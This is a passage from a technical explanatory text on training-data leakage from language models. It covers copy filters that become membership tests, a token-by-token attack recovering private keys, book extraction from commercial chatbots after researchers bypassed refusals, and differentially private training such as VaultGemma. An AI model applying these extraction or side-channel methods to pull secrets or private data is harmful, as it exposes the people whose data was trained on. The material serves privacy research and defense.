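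The proof of the data-processing inequality requires the filter's table F(y,z) to be the same for every value of the secret, but this filter's table depends on whether t was in the training data. Without the filter, the answer t adds 0.45 to the posterior vulnerability, because an attacker who sees t has to make the same guess in both cases. With the filter, the attacker sees a different display in each case and can make the best guess for each, so the two displays add 0.45 each, or 0.9 in total. An output-only filter can also split t into different displays, but it has to use the same proportions whether or not t was in the training data, so their contributions still add up to 0.45.

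The argument about Ada and Ben fails at the same point. Ben matched Ada by running a private copy of her filter, but he would need the training data to copy this one.

Ben can still guess what the filter would do, which gives a weaker bound. Suppose the filter makes n lookups during Ada's session, each with the result "match" or "no match". Ben tosses a coin in place of each lookup. With probability 1/2^n all his tosses agree with the true results, and he then does exactly as well as Ada. Therefore

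V(filtered) ≤ 2^n × V(unfiltered)

Each lookup can thus add at most 1 bit of min-entropy leakage, which gives some protection to long secrets. If the model leaks nothing about a random 128-bit key, an attacker needs at least 127 lookups for an even chance of recovering it. The bound does not protect membership, because membership is only one bit.

### Turning a filter into a membership test

*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi et al., 2023) studies leaks that come from the components around a model, such as output filters. If a filter blocks every run of k tokens that occurs in the training data, any run of k tokens the system displays was not in the training data. This holds regardless of what the model has memorized or what the attacker believed beforehand.

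It is harder to show that a text was in the training data. Memorization-free decoding, for example, silently replaces a blocked token. If the text doesn't appear, the filter may have blocked it, or the model may not have produced it even without the filter.

An attacker who can switch the filter off can tell these cases apart. The attacker finds a prompt that makes the unfiltered model write the text, then sends the same prompt with the filter on. If the reply changes, the filter intervened. The conclusion is certain only if the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt and the filter has no false matches.

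If the filter is permanent, the attacker can supply a context that makes the text by far the likeliest continuation. Let r be the probability that the model would write the text if nothing blocked it. When the text fails to appear, the odds of membership go up by a factor of

1/(1 − r)

This factor is 10 if r is 0.9 and 1,000 if r is 0.999. Here r measures how reliably the model continues a pattern in its prompt, which most language models do well even with text that wasn't in their training data. A developer therefore can't prevent the attack by keeping the model from memorizing anything. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that differentially private training doesn't help for the same reason.

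Here, "not in the training data" means only that a displayed text has no exact match in the filter's index. The model may still have learned it from altered copies. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers collected passages that a model could complete word for word, removed every n-gram match to them from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete some of the passages.

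### Dating Copilot's training data

Copilot lets users block suggestions that match public code. Debenedetti and colleagues used this filter to find out when the collection of Copilot's training data ended. They chose tqdm, a popular and frequently updated Python library, and randomly sampled changes whose code was still in the latest version. For each change, they tested whether Copilot could write the new code with the filter on.

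Copilot could write the code from every sampled change made after October 2021, but the filter blocked much of the older code. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that collection of the training data probably ended that month. The filter also let some older changes through, so the test wrongly classified them as absent from the training data. The filter's details were secret, but it appeared to use approximate matching, which may explain these errors.

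The evidence comes from one project and dates the filter's index, which might not have been the same as the training data, but the timing suggests that the two were closely related. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), GitHub introduced the blocking option in June 2022, so an index that ended in October 2021 would have been eight months out of date at launch. That would be odd for an index built specially for the filter, but not for one built from the training data. Copilot used an OpenAI model, and other OpenAI models of the period also had an October 2021 cutoff.

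### Recovering a key one token at a time

A membership test can only check a text that the attacker supplies. To extract an unknown text, an attacker can start from a part they already know and test each possible next token. The filter blocks the token that comes next in the training data, so the attacker adds that token to the known part and repeats.

Debenedetti and colleagues tried this on three GPT-Neo models with a simulated permanent filter. They put every 20-token run from the models' training data into a Bloom filter, then added 1,000 OpenSSH private keys, which are secret files people use to log in to other computers. This simulated a developer who had trained on the keys, but because the models had not actually trained on them, memorization could not help.

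The attacker knew only the standard header of a key file. The attack recovered about 90% of the keys.

| Model | Keys recovered | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 90.3% | 376,000 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion parameters | 90.0% | 338,000 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 89.8% | 344,000 |

The success rate hardly changed with the size of the model, as one would expect if the information came from the filter.

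Adaptive querying makes the attack practical. If each of L tokens could be any of N possibilities, guessing the whole secret at once means choosing among N^L candidates. Confirming one token before testing the next takes at most N × L tests. For a 20-token secret with 10,000 possible tokens at each position, that is at most 200,000 tests, compared with 10^80 candidates. An attacker who had to write all the queries in advance would lose this advantage, because each test has to include the tokens that earlier tests confirmed.

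But without the filter, even adaptively chosen queries would reveal nothing about the keys. The models were never trained on the keys, so their raw answers have the same probabilities whatever the keys are.

The token-by-token search also relies on the filter matching short runs. An attacker who knows 19 tokens can test a guess for the 20th with one lookup, but one who knows only 17 would have to guess three tokens together, out of 10^12 combinations, to get the first match. A filter that matches longer runs therefore requires the attacker to know more at the start, but doesn't slow the search after that.

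Errors in the test are a more serious obstacle. The test was over 99.9% accurate for each candidate token, but Base64, the notation used for the keys, has over 10,000 possible next tokens. Even one error in a thousand would leave about ten wrong candidates at every position. The search follows each candidate in turn and abandons it when no next token passes the test.

This works only if wrong paths die out. If a wrong token passes the test with probability f, each wrong path leads to 10,000f more on average, so f must be below about 1 in 10,000. Debenedetti and colleagues made the search more manageable by measuring how often each token occurs in a large sample of random Base64 data and favoring the common ones.

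In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri (2026) also use membership inference to guide extraction, but without a filter. They note that the usual method of generating text and then testing it for membership leaves around 90% of partially memorized training data unexplored. Their approach can reach some of that data, but only if the model has memorized part of the text, which the attack through the filter does not require.

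### How far the experiments apply to real products

The private-key experiment shows that a data-dependent filter can leak long secrets, but it did not extract a key from a real product. The researchers built the filter for GPT-Neo themselves, knew exactly how it worked, and had no limit on their queries.

Copilot's approximate matching would make the same search harder. An exact filter blocks only the correct next token. A filter that also blocks near matches may block many wrong tokens because the text before them is right, and the attacker then can't tell which candidate is correct. Approximate matching does much less to prevent membership inference, where the attacker has the whole text and only needs to learn whether something very similar is in the index.

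A missing suggestion doesn't prove a match, because other filters can also remove it. GitHub lists five checks on each suggestion, including ones for toxic language, code quality and unique identifiers, and Copilot may shorten or discard a suggestion that fails any of them. An attacker could partly correct for this by submitting similar texts known to be absent from the index and measuring how often they disappear.

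Some products tell users when a filter finds a match. Google's Gemini API, for example, can stop an answer and give the reason "RECITATION". According to Google's *Troubleshooting guide*, this means that the output "may resemble certain data", but the guide doesn't identify the data. In a forum thread titled *No response due to RECITATION finishReason*, one user reports that long runs of repeated syllables can trigger the message, and another reports that the same prompt may succeed on a second try. A single stop is therefore weak evidence that a particular text was in the training data.

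Debenedetti and colleagues chose Copilot partly because its training data was already public, so their experiment put nobody's secrets at risk. The harm they demonstrated was therefore limited, but the same reasoning applies to models trained on private data. If a hospital trained a model on patient letters and blocked exact copies of them, outsiders could test whether a particular letter was in the training data.

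### Changing the filter

Silently replacing blocked text instead of refusing does not close the leak. In the example with t, suppose the filter replaces t with the model's usual alternative. The user then never sees t if it was in the training data, and sees it with probability 0.9 if it was not. An attacker who guesses "out" after seeing t and "in" otherwise is still right 95% of the time.

Filtering without a visible refusal does make the attacker less certain in some runs. A visible refusal proves membership, while the absence of t makes the attacker only 91% sure, though a second independent query that also fails to produce t raises this to 99%. Rewriting matched text, as Zhang and colleagues do with BloomScrub, does not hide the match any better, because an attacker who supplied the original can see that the wording has changed.

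Limiting queries works well against extraction. At 1,000 queries a day, the average search for a key would take almost a year, although an attacker with many accounts could go faster. A limit does little against membership inference, which may take only one or two queries.

The filter could also make its decisions partly at random. Suppose it silently replaces a share b of training texts and a share a of all other texts. The attacker's advantage after one query is

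A = r(b − a)

With r = 0.9, b = 0.6 and a = 0.4, the advantage is 0.18 and the leakage is 0.239 bits. But this filter misses 40% of copies and wrongly replaces 40% of other text. The difference b − a makes the filter useful, and the attacker measures that same difference. A filter that catches 99% of copies and wrongly replaces 1% of other text leaks 0.912 bits.

Repeated queries can also weaken a randomized filter. If the filter with b = 0.6 and a = 0.4 makes a new random choice for every query, 20 queries raise the attacker's success rate from 59% to 79%. Fixing the choice for each stored run of tokens prevents this, but a 500-token text contains 491 different ten-token runs, and the attacker can test each one.

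A small rate of false matches is more useful against extraction. If more than about 1 in 10,000 wrong tokens trigger the filter, wrong paths in the search for a key multiply faster than they die out. An attacker could raise this threshold somewhat by trying common tokens first. A Bloom filter with a false-positive rate of 1% would easily exceed it, but would also needlessly change about one token in a hundred. It would barely hinder membership inference, because one displayed run is still enough to show that a text was absent.

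Debenedetti and colleagues also suggest using randomness against a related leak. To catch attackers who spread their queries over many accounts, some services log all users' queries and reject any that closely resemble an earlier one. Anyone can then submit an image to find out whether someone else has already sent it. In a test with 1,000 images that users had submitted and 1,000 that they had not, this method classified every image correctly. Debenedetti and colleagues propose rejecting a query only after a random number of similar ones, but leave the idea to future work.

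A copy filter could do the same by blocking t only if it appears in at least T training documents. Suppose the filter chooses T once for each text, with every whole number from 1 to 10 equally likely. One document then changes the chance of a block by only 10 percentage points. The advantage falls to 0.09 and the leakage to 0.124 bits, even if the attacker has planted other copies of t in the training data. The filter still always blocks text that appears in ten or more documents, which models are most likely to reproduce, but it usually lets through rare text, even when a model has memorized it. T has to vary between texts because an attacker could discover a shared T by planting test texts, then plant T − 1 copies of the target so that one more copy would decide the outcome.

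The most reliable change is to have the filter match only text that the attacker could already look up. If the filter's index is public, an attacker can work out in advance whether it will block a text, so the block reveals nothing new, as with a refusal from a simulatable auditor. Given the index, the filter's decision again depends only on the model's output, so the data-processing inequality applies.

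| What the filter does | Chance of a correct guess about t after one query | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Refuses every match | 0.95 | 0.926 bits |
| Silently replaces every match | 0.95 | 0.926 bits |
| Silently replaces 60% of matches and 40% of other texts | 0.59 | 0.239 bits |
| Blocks t if it appears in at least a random number of documents, from 1 to 10 | 0.545 | 0.124 bits |
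| Blocks only matches with a public index that does not contain t | 0.5 | 0 bits |

### Copilot's filter today

Copilot's current filter is close to the public-index design. GitHub states that the filter compares a suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters in total, with an index of all public repositories on GitHub. The index excludes private repositories and code hosted elsewhere. A blocked suggestion is therefore evidence that similar code is in the index, but much weaker evidence that a particular model trained on that code.

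The index can contain code that is no longer public, because GitHub refreshes it only every few months. Suppose a programmer accidentally publishes a file containing a password and removes it the next day. If the index was built in between, someone who guesses the file's contents can still use the filter to confirm them, even though the file is no longer on the site. Removing passwords and keys from the index would prevent this.

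According to GitHub, users with individual accounts can choose to block or allow matches, while members of an organization inherit its setting. If a user allows matches, Copilot shows which public files contain similar code and which licenses apply, according to GitHub. This discloses more about the index than a block does, but the files it points to are normally open to everyone.

The blocking setting doesn't apply to Copilot's coding agent, which carries out programming tasks on its own. The agent records matches in a log instead, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (February 2026).

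Copilot's training data is also no longer limited to public code. Since April 24, 2026, GitHub may train models on what people with individual plans type into Copilot and receive from it, unless they opt out. Business and enterprise customers are exempt. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) explains that this data can include snippets from work in a private repository, although GitHub does not train on the repository's stored files. GitHub says it uses filters to detect and remove sensitive data.

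The public index doesn't cover these private snippets, so the copy filter can't reveal whether they were in the training data or stop a model from repeating them. If GitHub added them to the index, the filter would block more copies, but it would also let outsiders test for private code.

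## Books and other text recovered from deployed chatbots

Commercial chatbots can leak memorized text despite their refusal training and filters. Some of these safeguards failed when researchers tested them, and the researchers recovered text ranging from short fragments to nearly complete books.

### ChatGPT in 2023

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) measured how often ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, copied text from its training data. OpenAI had not published that data, so the researchers assembled nine terabytes of public web text and counted any 50-token run of ChatGPT's output that appeared in it as memorized.

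With ordinary prompts, only 0.02% of ChatGPT's output fell in such runs, compared with 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related OpenAI model that continues text instead of chatting. By this test, ChatGPT seemed more private than any other model in the study.

A different kind of query then made ChatGPT produce training data about 150 times as often. For $200, the researchers recovered over 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. When they checked 15,000 outputs for personal details, 16.9% contained real details that the model had memorized. They estimated that they could recover about a gigabyte of text with a larger budget. The query did not work on the other commercial models they tried. They gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing.

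Both tests used the same model and differed only in their queries, so the 0.02% figure described one unsuccessful attack rather than the system's leakage.

Nasr and colleagues also tried the usual completion test on text that they knew ChatGPT had memorized. They took the 1,000 longest passages it had produced, supplied all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked for the rest. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of them, so a tester who relied on its completions would have missed nearly all of this memorization. The Instruct model completed 75%.

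An attacker who extracts text from a chatbot still needs some way to tell whether it was memorized or invented. The researchers searched the web by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs and found 150 of them.

### Thirteen books and four chatbots

Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover whole books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 in August and September 2025. They chose thirteen books, eleven of them under copyright in the United States. An open model, Llama 3.1 70B, had heavily memorized most of the thirteen. They gave each chatbot part of a book's opening, typically a sentence or two, and repeatedly asked it to continue.

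Near-verbatim recall is the share of a book's words that the output reproduces in order and in long passages. The calculation joins matching stretches separated by only a few words, then discards any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words. The score therefore excludes short coincidental matches, but also genuine text that appears in the wrong order.

The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

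| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage, in words | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 31 | $1.37 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers had to bypass their safeguards. Claude then reproduced nearly the whole book, but GPT-4.1 refused again at the end of the first chapter. Its refusals varied between attempts, and a more intensive procedure recovered more text. Grok 3 refused partway through *1984*, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty answer with a notice about recitation.

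*Harry Potter* yielded an unusually large amount of text. Most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, and GPT-4.1 reproduced no long passage of *A Game of Thrones*. Claude reproduced more than 94% of four books: *Harry Potter*, *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. The last two are in the public domain. None of the four models could continue a novel published on July 31, 2025, after their training data ended, which is evidence that the recovered text came from training.

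Ahmed and colleagues decline to rank the four models because they tuned the settings separately for each one, made different numbers of requests, and mostly report the best single run. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these figures can't be used to estimate what current chatbots leak. The researchers notified the companies in September 2025 and found that the procedure still worked on some systems 90 days later.

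### Each reply becomes part of the next request

The book experiments used adaptive querying. Each request to continue was added to the conversation so far, so the passage the model had just produced became context for the next passage. An attacker who had to write every request in advance would have needed the book itself to supply the same context. The data-processing inequality still holds, as it did for Ada and Ben.

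The same dependence can also mislead an attacker, because if a model departs from the book, later requests build on invented text. GPT-4.1's continuation of *A Game of Thrones* kept the book's characters and events but not its wording. Ahmed and colleagues could identify the invented parts because they had the book, but an attacker without a copy could easily mistake them for the original.

Critics of extraction tests object that an attacker who supplies a book's opening already knows part of it. In leakage terms, the supplied text belongs in the prior, and only the remaining text is secret. This matters in the usual laboratory test, where the tester supplies half of the 100 tokens, but very little for *Harry Potter*, because the researchers supplied a tiny part of a book that has about 77,000 words by Cooper's count.

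The objection is stronger for private documents, whose opening lines an outsider may not know. Nasr and colleagues tested the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model with and without such text. When they supplied the text that came before each passage in a test set, the model completed 5,010 passages. They then used short random prompts from Wikipedia, without consulting the model's training data. Over several hundred billion generated tokens, the model reproduced 1,799 of those passages, plus 618 others that the completion test had missed.

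In the extreme case, the attacker supplies the whole text and asks the model to repeat it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,000 passages from a chat model's training data and 3,000 that were not in it. The model repeated both kinds equally often, so a perfect copy was no evidence that the model had trained on the passage.

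### Why refusal training is not an output filter

A model trained to refuse generates its own answers instead of processing the old model's, so the data-processing inequality does not guarantee that its answers leak less.

A chatbot could even leak more than the original model it was trained from. Suppose the original model has memorized a four-digit code, and an attacker considers all 10,000 possibilities equally likely. This model only continues documents, so when someone asks for the code, it writes more questions. The probabilities of those questions don't depend on the code, so this query leaks nothing. The developer then trains the model to answer ordinary questions and refuse dangerous ones. The new model prints the code half the time and refuses otherwise, which leaks 12.3 bits, as in the earlier phone-number example. No output-only filter could have produced this leak from the original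 model's answers to that query, because those answers contained no information about the code.

The inequality does apply to the weights. If the developer chooses the additional training data without consulting the secret, the new weights are a processed version of the original ones. Anyone with the original weights could carry out the same training. Therefore

V(new model's answers) ≤ V(new weights) ≤ V(original weights)

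V(original model's answers) ≤ V(original weights)

Neither line compares the new model's answers with the original model's answers.

The condition on the additional training data can fail in practice. If a developer writes refusal examples from a list of books in the original training set, the new model may refuse requests about those books and answer similar requests about other books. Its refusals could then reveal which books were on the list, much as a data-dependent filter reveals what is in its index.

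Refusal training can still greatly reduce how much memorized text ordinary users see. ChatGPT and the Instruct model had memorized many of the same passages, but ChatGPT completed far fewer of them. But with the unusual query, ChatGPT produced training data about three times as often as the Instruct model did with ordinary prompts. That comparison uses different queries for the two models, so it doesn't show which one leaks more overall.

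### Recall after fine-tuning

If refusal training leaves memorized text in the weights, further training may make it accessible again. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026). In their main experiment, they fine-tuned each model on Haruki Murakami's novels to expand plot summaries into full text. They then gave it summaries of passages from 51 books by other authors.

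They collected 100 answers for each passage of 300 to 500 words and compared every answer with the whole book. Their coverage score is the share of the book's words that appear in at least one answer as part of a matching run of five or more words. They excluded five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4% coverage across all 81 books in the study, and its longest matching run was 26 words. After fine-tuning on Murakami, the three models averaged 48.5% coverage of the other authors' books. Coverage exceeded 85% for some books, and the longest run in a single answer exceeded 460 words.

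A test on Llama 3.1 405B separates the stages more clearly because Meta has released the model's weights from before and after chatbot training. The original model's coverage reached 92.0%. Chatbot training lowered it to between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book, and fine-tuning on Murakami then raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

The fine-tuning data did not include the test books, so the recovered text did not come from it. For *The Handmaid's Tale*, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels recovered about as much text as fine-tuning on Murakami's, while fine-tuning on computer-generated stories recovered much less. Liu and colleagues conclude that training on real books reactivates text that the model memorized earlier.

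The inequality supports the part of this conclusion about the weights. Fine-tuning is a form of processing, so it can't add information about a book beyond what the earlier weights and the new training data contain. If a fine-tuned model reproduces hundreds of consecutive words that were not in its prompt or fine-tuning data, the refusal-trained weights must already have contained the information needed to produce them.

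An output filter is separate from the model's weights, so fine-tuning does not remove it. Google's filter lowered some of Gemini's scores in these experiments. When the filter withheld an answer, it sometimes returned the title of the matching book. Liu and colleagues infer that Google keeps copies of these books to compare outputs against. As with Copilot's filter, a match is weaker evidence about the model's own training data.

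### The dispute over short matches

This coverage score uses the five-word matches that Cooper criticizes. Cooper, who also worked on the study of thirteen books, accepts that the longest runs are genuine and that fine-tuning can reveal memorized text, but objects to treating a coverage of 85% or 90% as a measure of how much of a book the model has memorized.

A hundred answers per passage add up to about 100 times as much text as the book, so many matches could occur by chance. Cooper points out that 24 of the 243 book-model pairs had coverage between 20% and 51% even though no answer reproduced more than 20 consecutive words of the requested passage.

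The prompts could also have supplied some of the wording. Each summary was about half as long as the original passage and kept its sentence order. If a summary mentions Frodo, Sam and a trip down to the marsh, a capable model might write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorized the sentence. Excluding five-word runs that appear in the prompt doesn't remove phrases the model assembled from separate words in the prompt.

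Cooper and colleagues provide evidence of how much length matters. They gave the open model OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and of 5,000 newer passages.

| Length of the required continuation | Passages from the training data | False-positive level set by newer passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

For 10-token continuations, the false-positive level was about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate. For 50-token continuations, it was close to zero, and the one match that kept it above zero was older text reused in a newer article.

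Cooper also faults Liu and colleagues for not reporting the lengths of their matches, but another version of their paper reports them. In the experiments on other authors' books, 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Average coverage was 48.5%, so the long runs made up roughly 3% of a typical book. The share was much higher for some books, such as *Coraline*, where runs of at least 50 words made up 68.9% of the book in GPT-4o's answers.

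In that version, Liu and colleagues also estimated how much coverage arises by chance by comparing books with answers about unrelated books. The average was 11.1%. This control detects coincidental phrases but not wording that came from the summary, because the summaries behind those answers described other books. Cooper recommends running the whole procedure on books published after the model's training data ends, which would test for both problems.

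The long runs alone show that fine-tuning restored recall of some books, because they don't depend on the five-word threshold and a model could hardly assemble hundreds of consecutive words correctly from a summary. The coverage scores are much weaker evidence of how much of a typical book the models had memorized.

Cooper also disputes that the output could replace a purchased book. Cooper estimates that generating the answers cost at least $11,500 for GPT-4o alone. The matches are scattered among other text and may be out of order, so a reader would need the book to put them together, and the researchers needed it to write the summaries. Someone who already has the book can't learn its wording from this procedure, but the long runs would still be strong evidence that the book was in the training data.

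### Extraction over repeated samples

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a passage that fails to appear once may appear on a later try. If a model produces the passage with probability q each time, and the tries are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − q)^n

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, use this formula to define extraction. A passage is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if it appears at least once in n tries with probability p or more. This requires

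n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

The usual one-try test always picks the most likely next token, so it can miss a memorized passage. In one example, Pythia 12B matched the true text for 36 tokens, but the correct 37th token was the second most likely, so the test picked a different one and the output never returned to the original. With random sampling, the model produced the whole 50-token passage 16.2% of the time, so an attacker would need about six tries on average.

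An output-only filter that blocks copies some of the time lowers q. If it blocks 90% of the copies of this passage and decides independently for each answer, the probability of seeing the passage on any one try falls to 1.62%.

| Number of tries | Chance of seeing the passage, no filter | Chance of seeing the passage, with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2% | 1.6% |
| 6 | 65.4% | 9.3% |
| 14 | 91.6% | 20.4% |
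| 141 | over 99.99% | 90.0% |

As in the earlier membership example, an attacker can offset the filter with more queries, here about ten times as many.

An attacker who gets 14 different answers, one of which is the correct passage, still has to choose among them. Hayes and colleagues point out that attackers can often check sensitive details, such as phone or credit card numbers, by other means. An attacker who can do this needs only one correct answer among many.

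A tester can calculate q without repeated sampling by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each correct token in turn. Hayes and colleagues did this for 10,000 emails from the Pile, using the first 50 tokens of each as the prompt. For Pythia 2.8B, 1.3% of the emails were extractable under the one-try test, compared with 9.04% under the new measure with enough tries. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

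The one-try test can also overstate the risk from users who make only a few attempts. For Pythia 2.8B, the share of emails that were almost certain to appear (p = 0.999) reached the one-try figure only after more than 169 tries. The choice of test can also change which model looks safer. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B in the one-try test, but with p held constant, GPT-Neo leaked more at every number of tries.

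With enough tries, a model might produce a passage it never memorized. To check for this, Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on 10,000 emails not in the training data. With 500,000 tries and p = 0.9, Pythia 2.8B could produce 0.3% of these emails, compared with 4.4% of the training emails.

This calculation requires the model's probabilities, which many chatbots don't provide. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) also notes that prompting with the start of a passage works better on models that continue text than on models trained to converse.

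Cooper and colleagues use the same formula to separate what a model has memorized from what an attacker could realistically extract. They calculated the probability that Llama 3.1 70B would produce each 50-token passage of *The Da Vinci Code* from the 50 tokens before it. They did the same for a later book by the same author, published after the model's training cutoff. They counted a passage as memorized only if its probability exceeded that of every passage of original prose in the later book.

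By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the book was in passages that an attacker would have a 95% chance of seeing within 100,000 tries. Some of the other memorized passages were so improbable that sampling them at a thousand tries per second would take longer than the age of the universe.

A query limit could therefore prevent much of the memorized text from being recovered by repeated sampling. But these figures apply to one model and one prompt for each passage. A different prompt or further training can raise q, so a limit that works for one kind of request may be far too high for another.

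## Differentially private training and differentially private answers

Differential privacy can bound leakage for every prompt and any number of queries. A developer can apply it during training, so that the weights reveal little about any one record, or apply it separately to each answer.

### The definition

Take two training sets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A randomized training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

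P(result in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, without the record) + δ

and the same holds with the two training sets exchanged. If δ is zero and ε is 1, for example, including a record can make no result more than 2.72 times as likely, or less than 1/2.72 times as likely. The bound applies to each record separately, including the most unusual ones, so a good average can't hide a few exposed people.

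### Clipped, noisy gradients

In ordinary training, a program draws a batch of records and calculates a gradient for each one. The gradient is the direction of change in the weights that reduces the model's error on that record fastest. The program then moves the weights by the average of these gradients, with no limit on how far one unusual record can push them.

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, adds two steps. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length C to exactly C, which is known as clipping. It then adds random Gaussian noise to the sum:

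update = (sum of clipped gradients + noise) / batch size

The noise in each direction has a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier.

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), σ was 0.614, the average batch had about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and training took 100,000 steps. One sequence could change a batch's sum by as much as C, and noise with a standard deviation of only 0.614C in any direction would not hide that change well in a single step. But the 13 trillion tokens of training data make about 12.7 billion sequences, so each one entered only about four random batches during training. An attacker doesn't know which batches, and this uncertainty provides much of the protection.

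### Why more queries do not help

A user's answers depend on the training data only through the weights. Every conversation is therefore a processed version of the weights, however the user chooses the queries. For any number of queries n,

V_n(answers) ≤ V(weights)

The bound does not grow with n. It also holds against an attacker who downloads the weights, as anyone can with VaultGemma. Wang, Lin and Fanti (2024), in *Statistic Maximal Leakage*, list this post-processing property as one reason differential privacy is widely used.

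For example, suppose training always produces one of two models, and only the first tends to write a text t. Training produces the first model 73.1% of the time if t was in the training data and 26.9% of the time if it wasn't. These probabilities satisfy the definition with ε = 1 and δ = 0. With enough queries, an attacker can identify the model with near certainty, but their guess about whether t was in the training data will still be right only 73.1% of the time.

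### From epsilon to a chance of a correct guess

Suppose an attacker considers it equally likely that a record was or was not in the training data. If δ is zero, no output can raise the odds of either possibility above e^ε, so

V ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

| ε | Highest possible chance of a correct guess | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.070 bits |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.548 bits |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.817 bits |
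| 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 bits |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.9999 bits |

An ε of 10 therefore guarantees almost nothing at even odds, although a real attack may do much worse than the limit.

With δ = 0, the limit on the odds holds after every output. Saeidian and colleagues relate this guarantee to the min-entropy family of measures by proving that differential privacy with δ = 0 is equivalent to several limits on pointwise maximal leakage. They also find that noisy answers can leak much less than ε implies when the data has high min-entropy, meaning that even its most likely value is improbable.

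The prior matters here too. If only one record in ten is a member, an ε of 2 limits the attacker to at most 45% confidence that a given record is a member. "Non-member" remains the best guess, so the min-entropy leakage is zero.

Differential privacy also limits extraction. Suppose one training record contains the phone number from earlier, with its 10,000 equally likely endings. Whatever the digits are, each output is at most e^ε times as probable as it would be without the record. The column maxima therefore add up to at most e^ε, which gives

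V ≤ e^ε / 10,000

leakage ≤ ε / ln 2

For ε = 2, the attacker's chance is at most 7.4 in 10,000, and the leakage is at most 2.9 bits.

A non-zero δ raises the limit for membership to (e^ε + δ)/(1 + e^ε) and adds δ to the limit for the phone number. These changes are negligible if δ is tiny, but the limit on the attacker's confidence may fail in rare runs. The definition would allow a procedure that published each record with probability δ and otherwise ignored the data. With VaultGemma's δ of 1.1 × 10^−10, such a procedure would publish an average of 1.4 of the 12.7 billion sequences. This is why δ has to be small compared with one divided by the number of records. DP-SGD does not work like this procedure, and with its Gaussian noise, slightly exceeding the limit is much more likely than complete disclosure.

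### What VaultGemma protects, and what it costs

VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10 for each 1,024-token sequence. In Google's announcement, *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in only one sequence. The model can still learn a fact that appears in many sequences.

Google's researchers checked VaultGemma for memorization by running the usual 50-token completion test on about a million training passages. The model completed none of them, even when the researchers accepted completions that differed from the original text by up to 10%. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy reproduced some passages. A completion test can miss memorized text, as it did with ChatGPT, but VaultGemma's privacy guarantee doesn't depend on the test.

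This protection reduces the model's quality. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write Wikipedia articles and used another model to check each claim against the real article. The last two rows of the table give their results, and the other rows come from Google's own tests.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters |
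|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Correct claims, science articles | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |
| Correct claims, articles about AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |

Sinha and McKenna compare VaultGemma's quality to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. On the science articles, VaultGemma did about as well as GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and could not have trained on them. The comparison with Gemma 3 doesn't isolate the effect of private training, because the two models also differ in their training data and design. Gemma 2, which shares VaultGemma's training data, scored 50.3% on the science articles, but the version that Ramesh and colleagues tested has twice as many parameters as VaultGemma.

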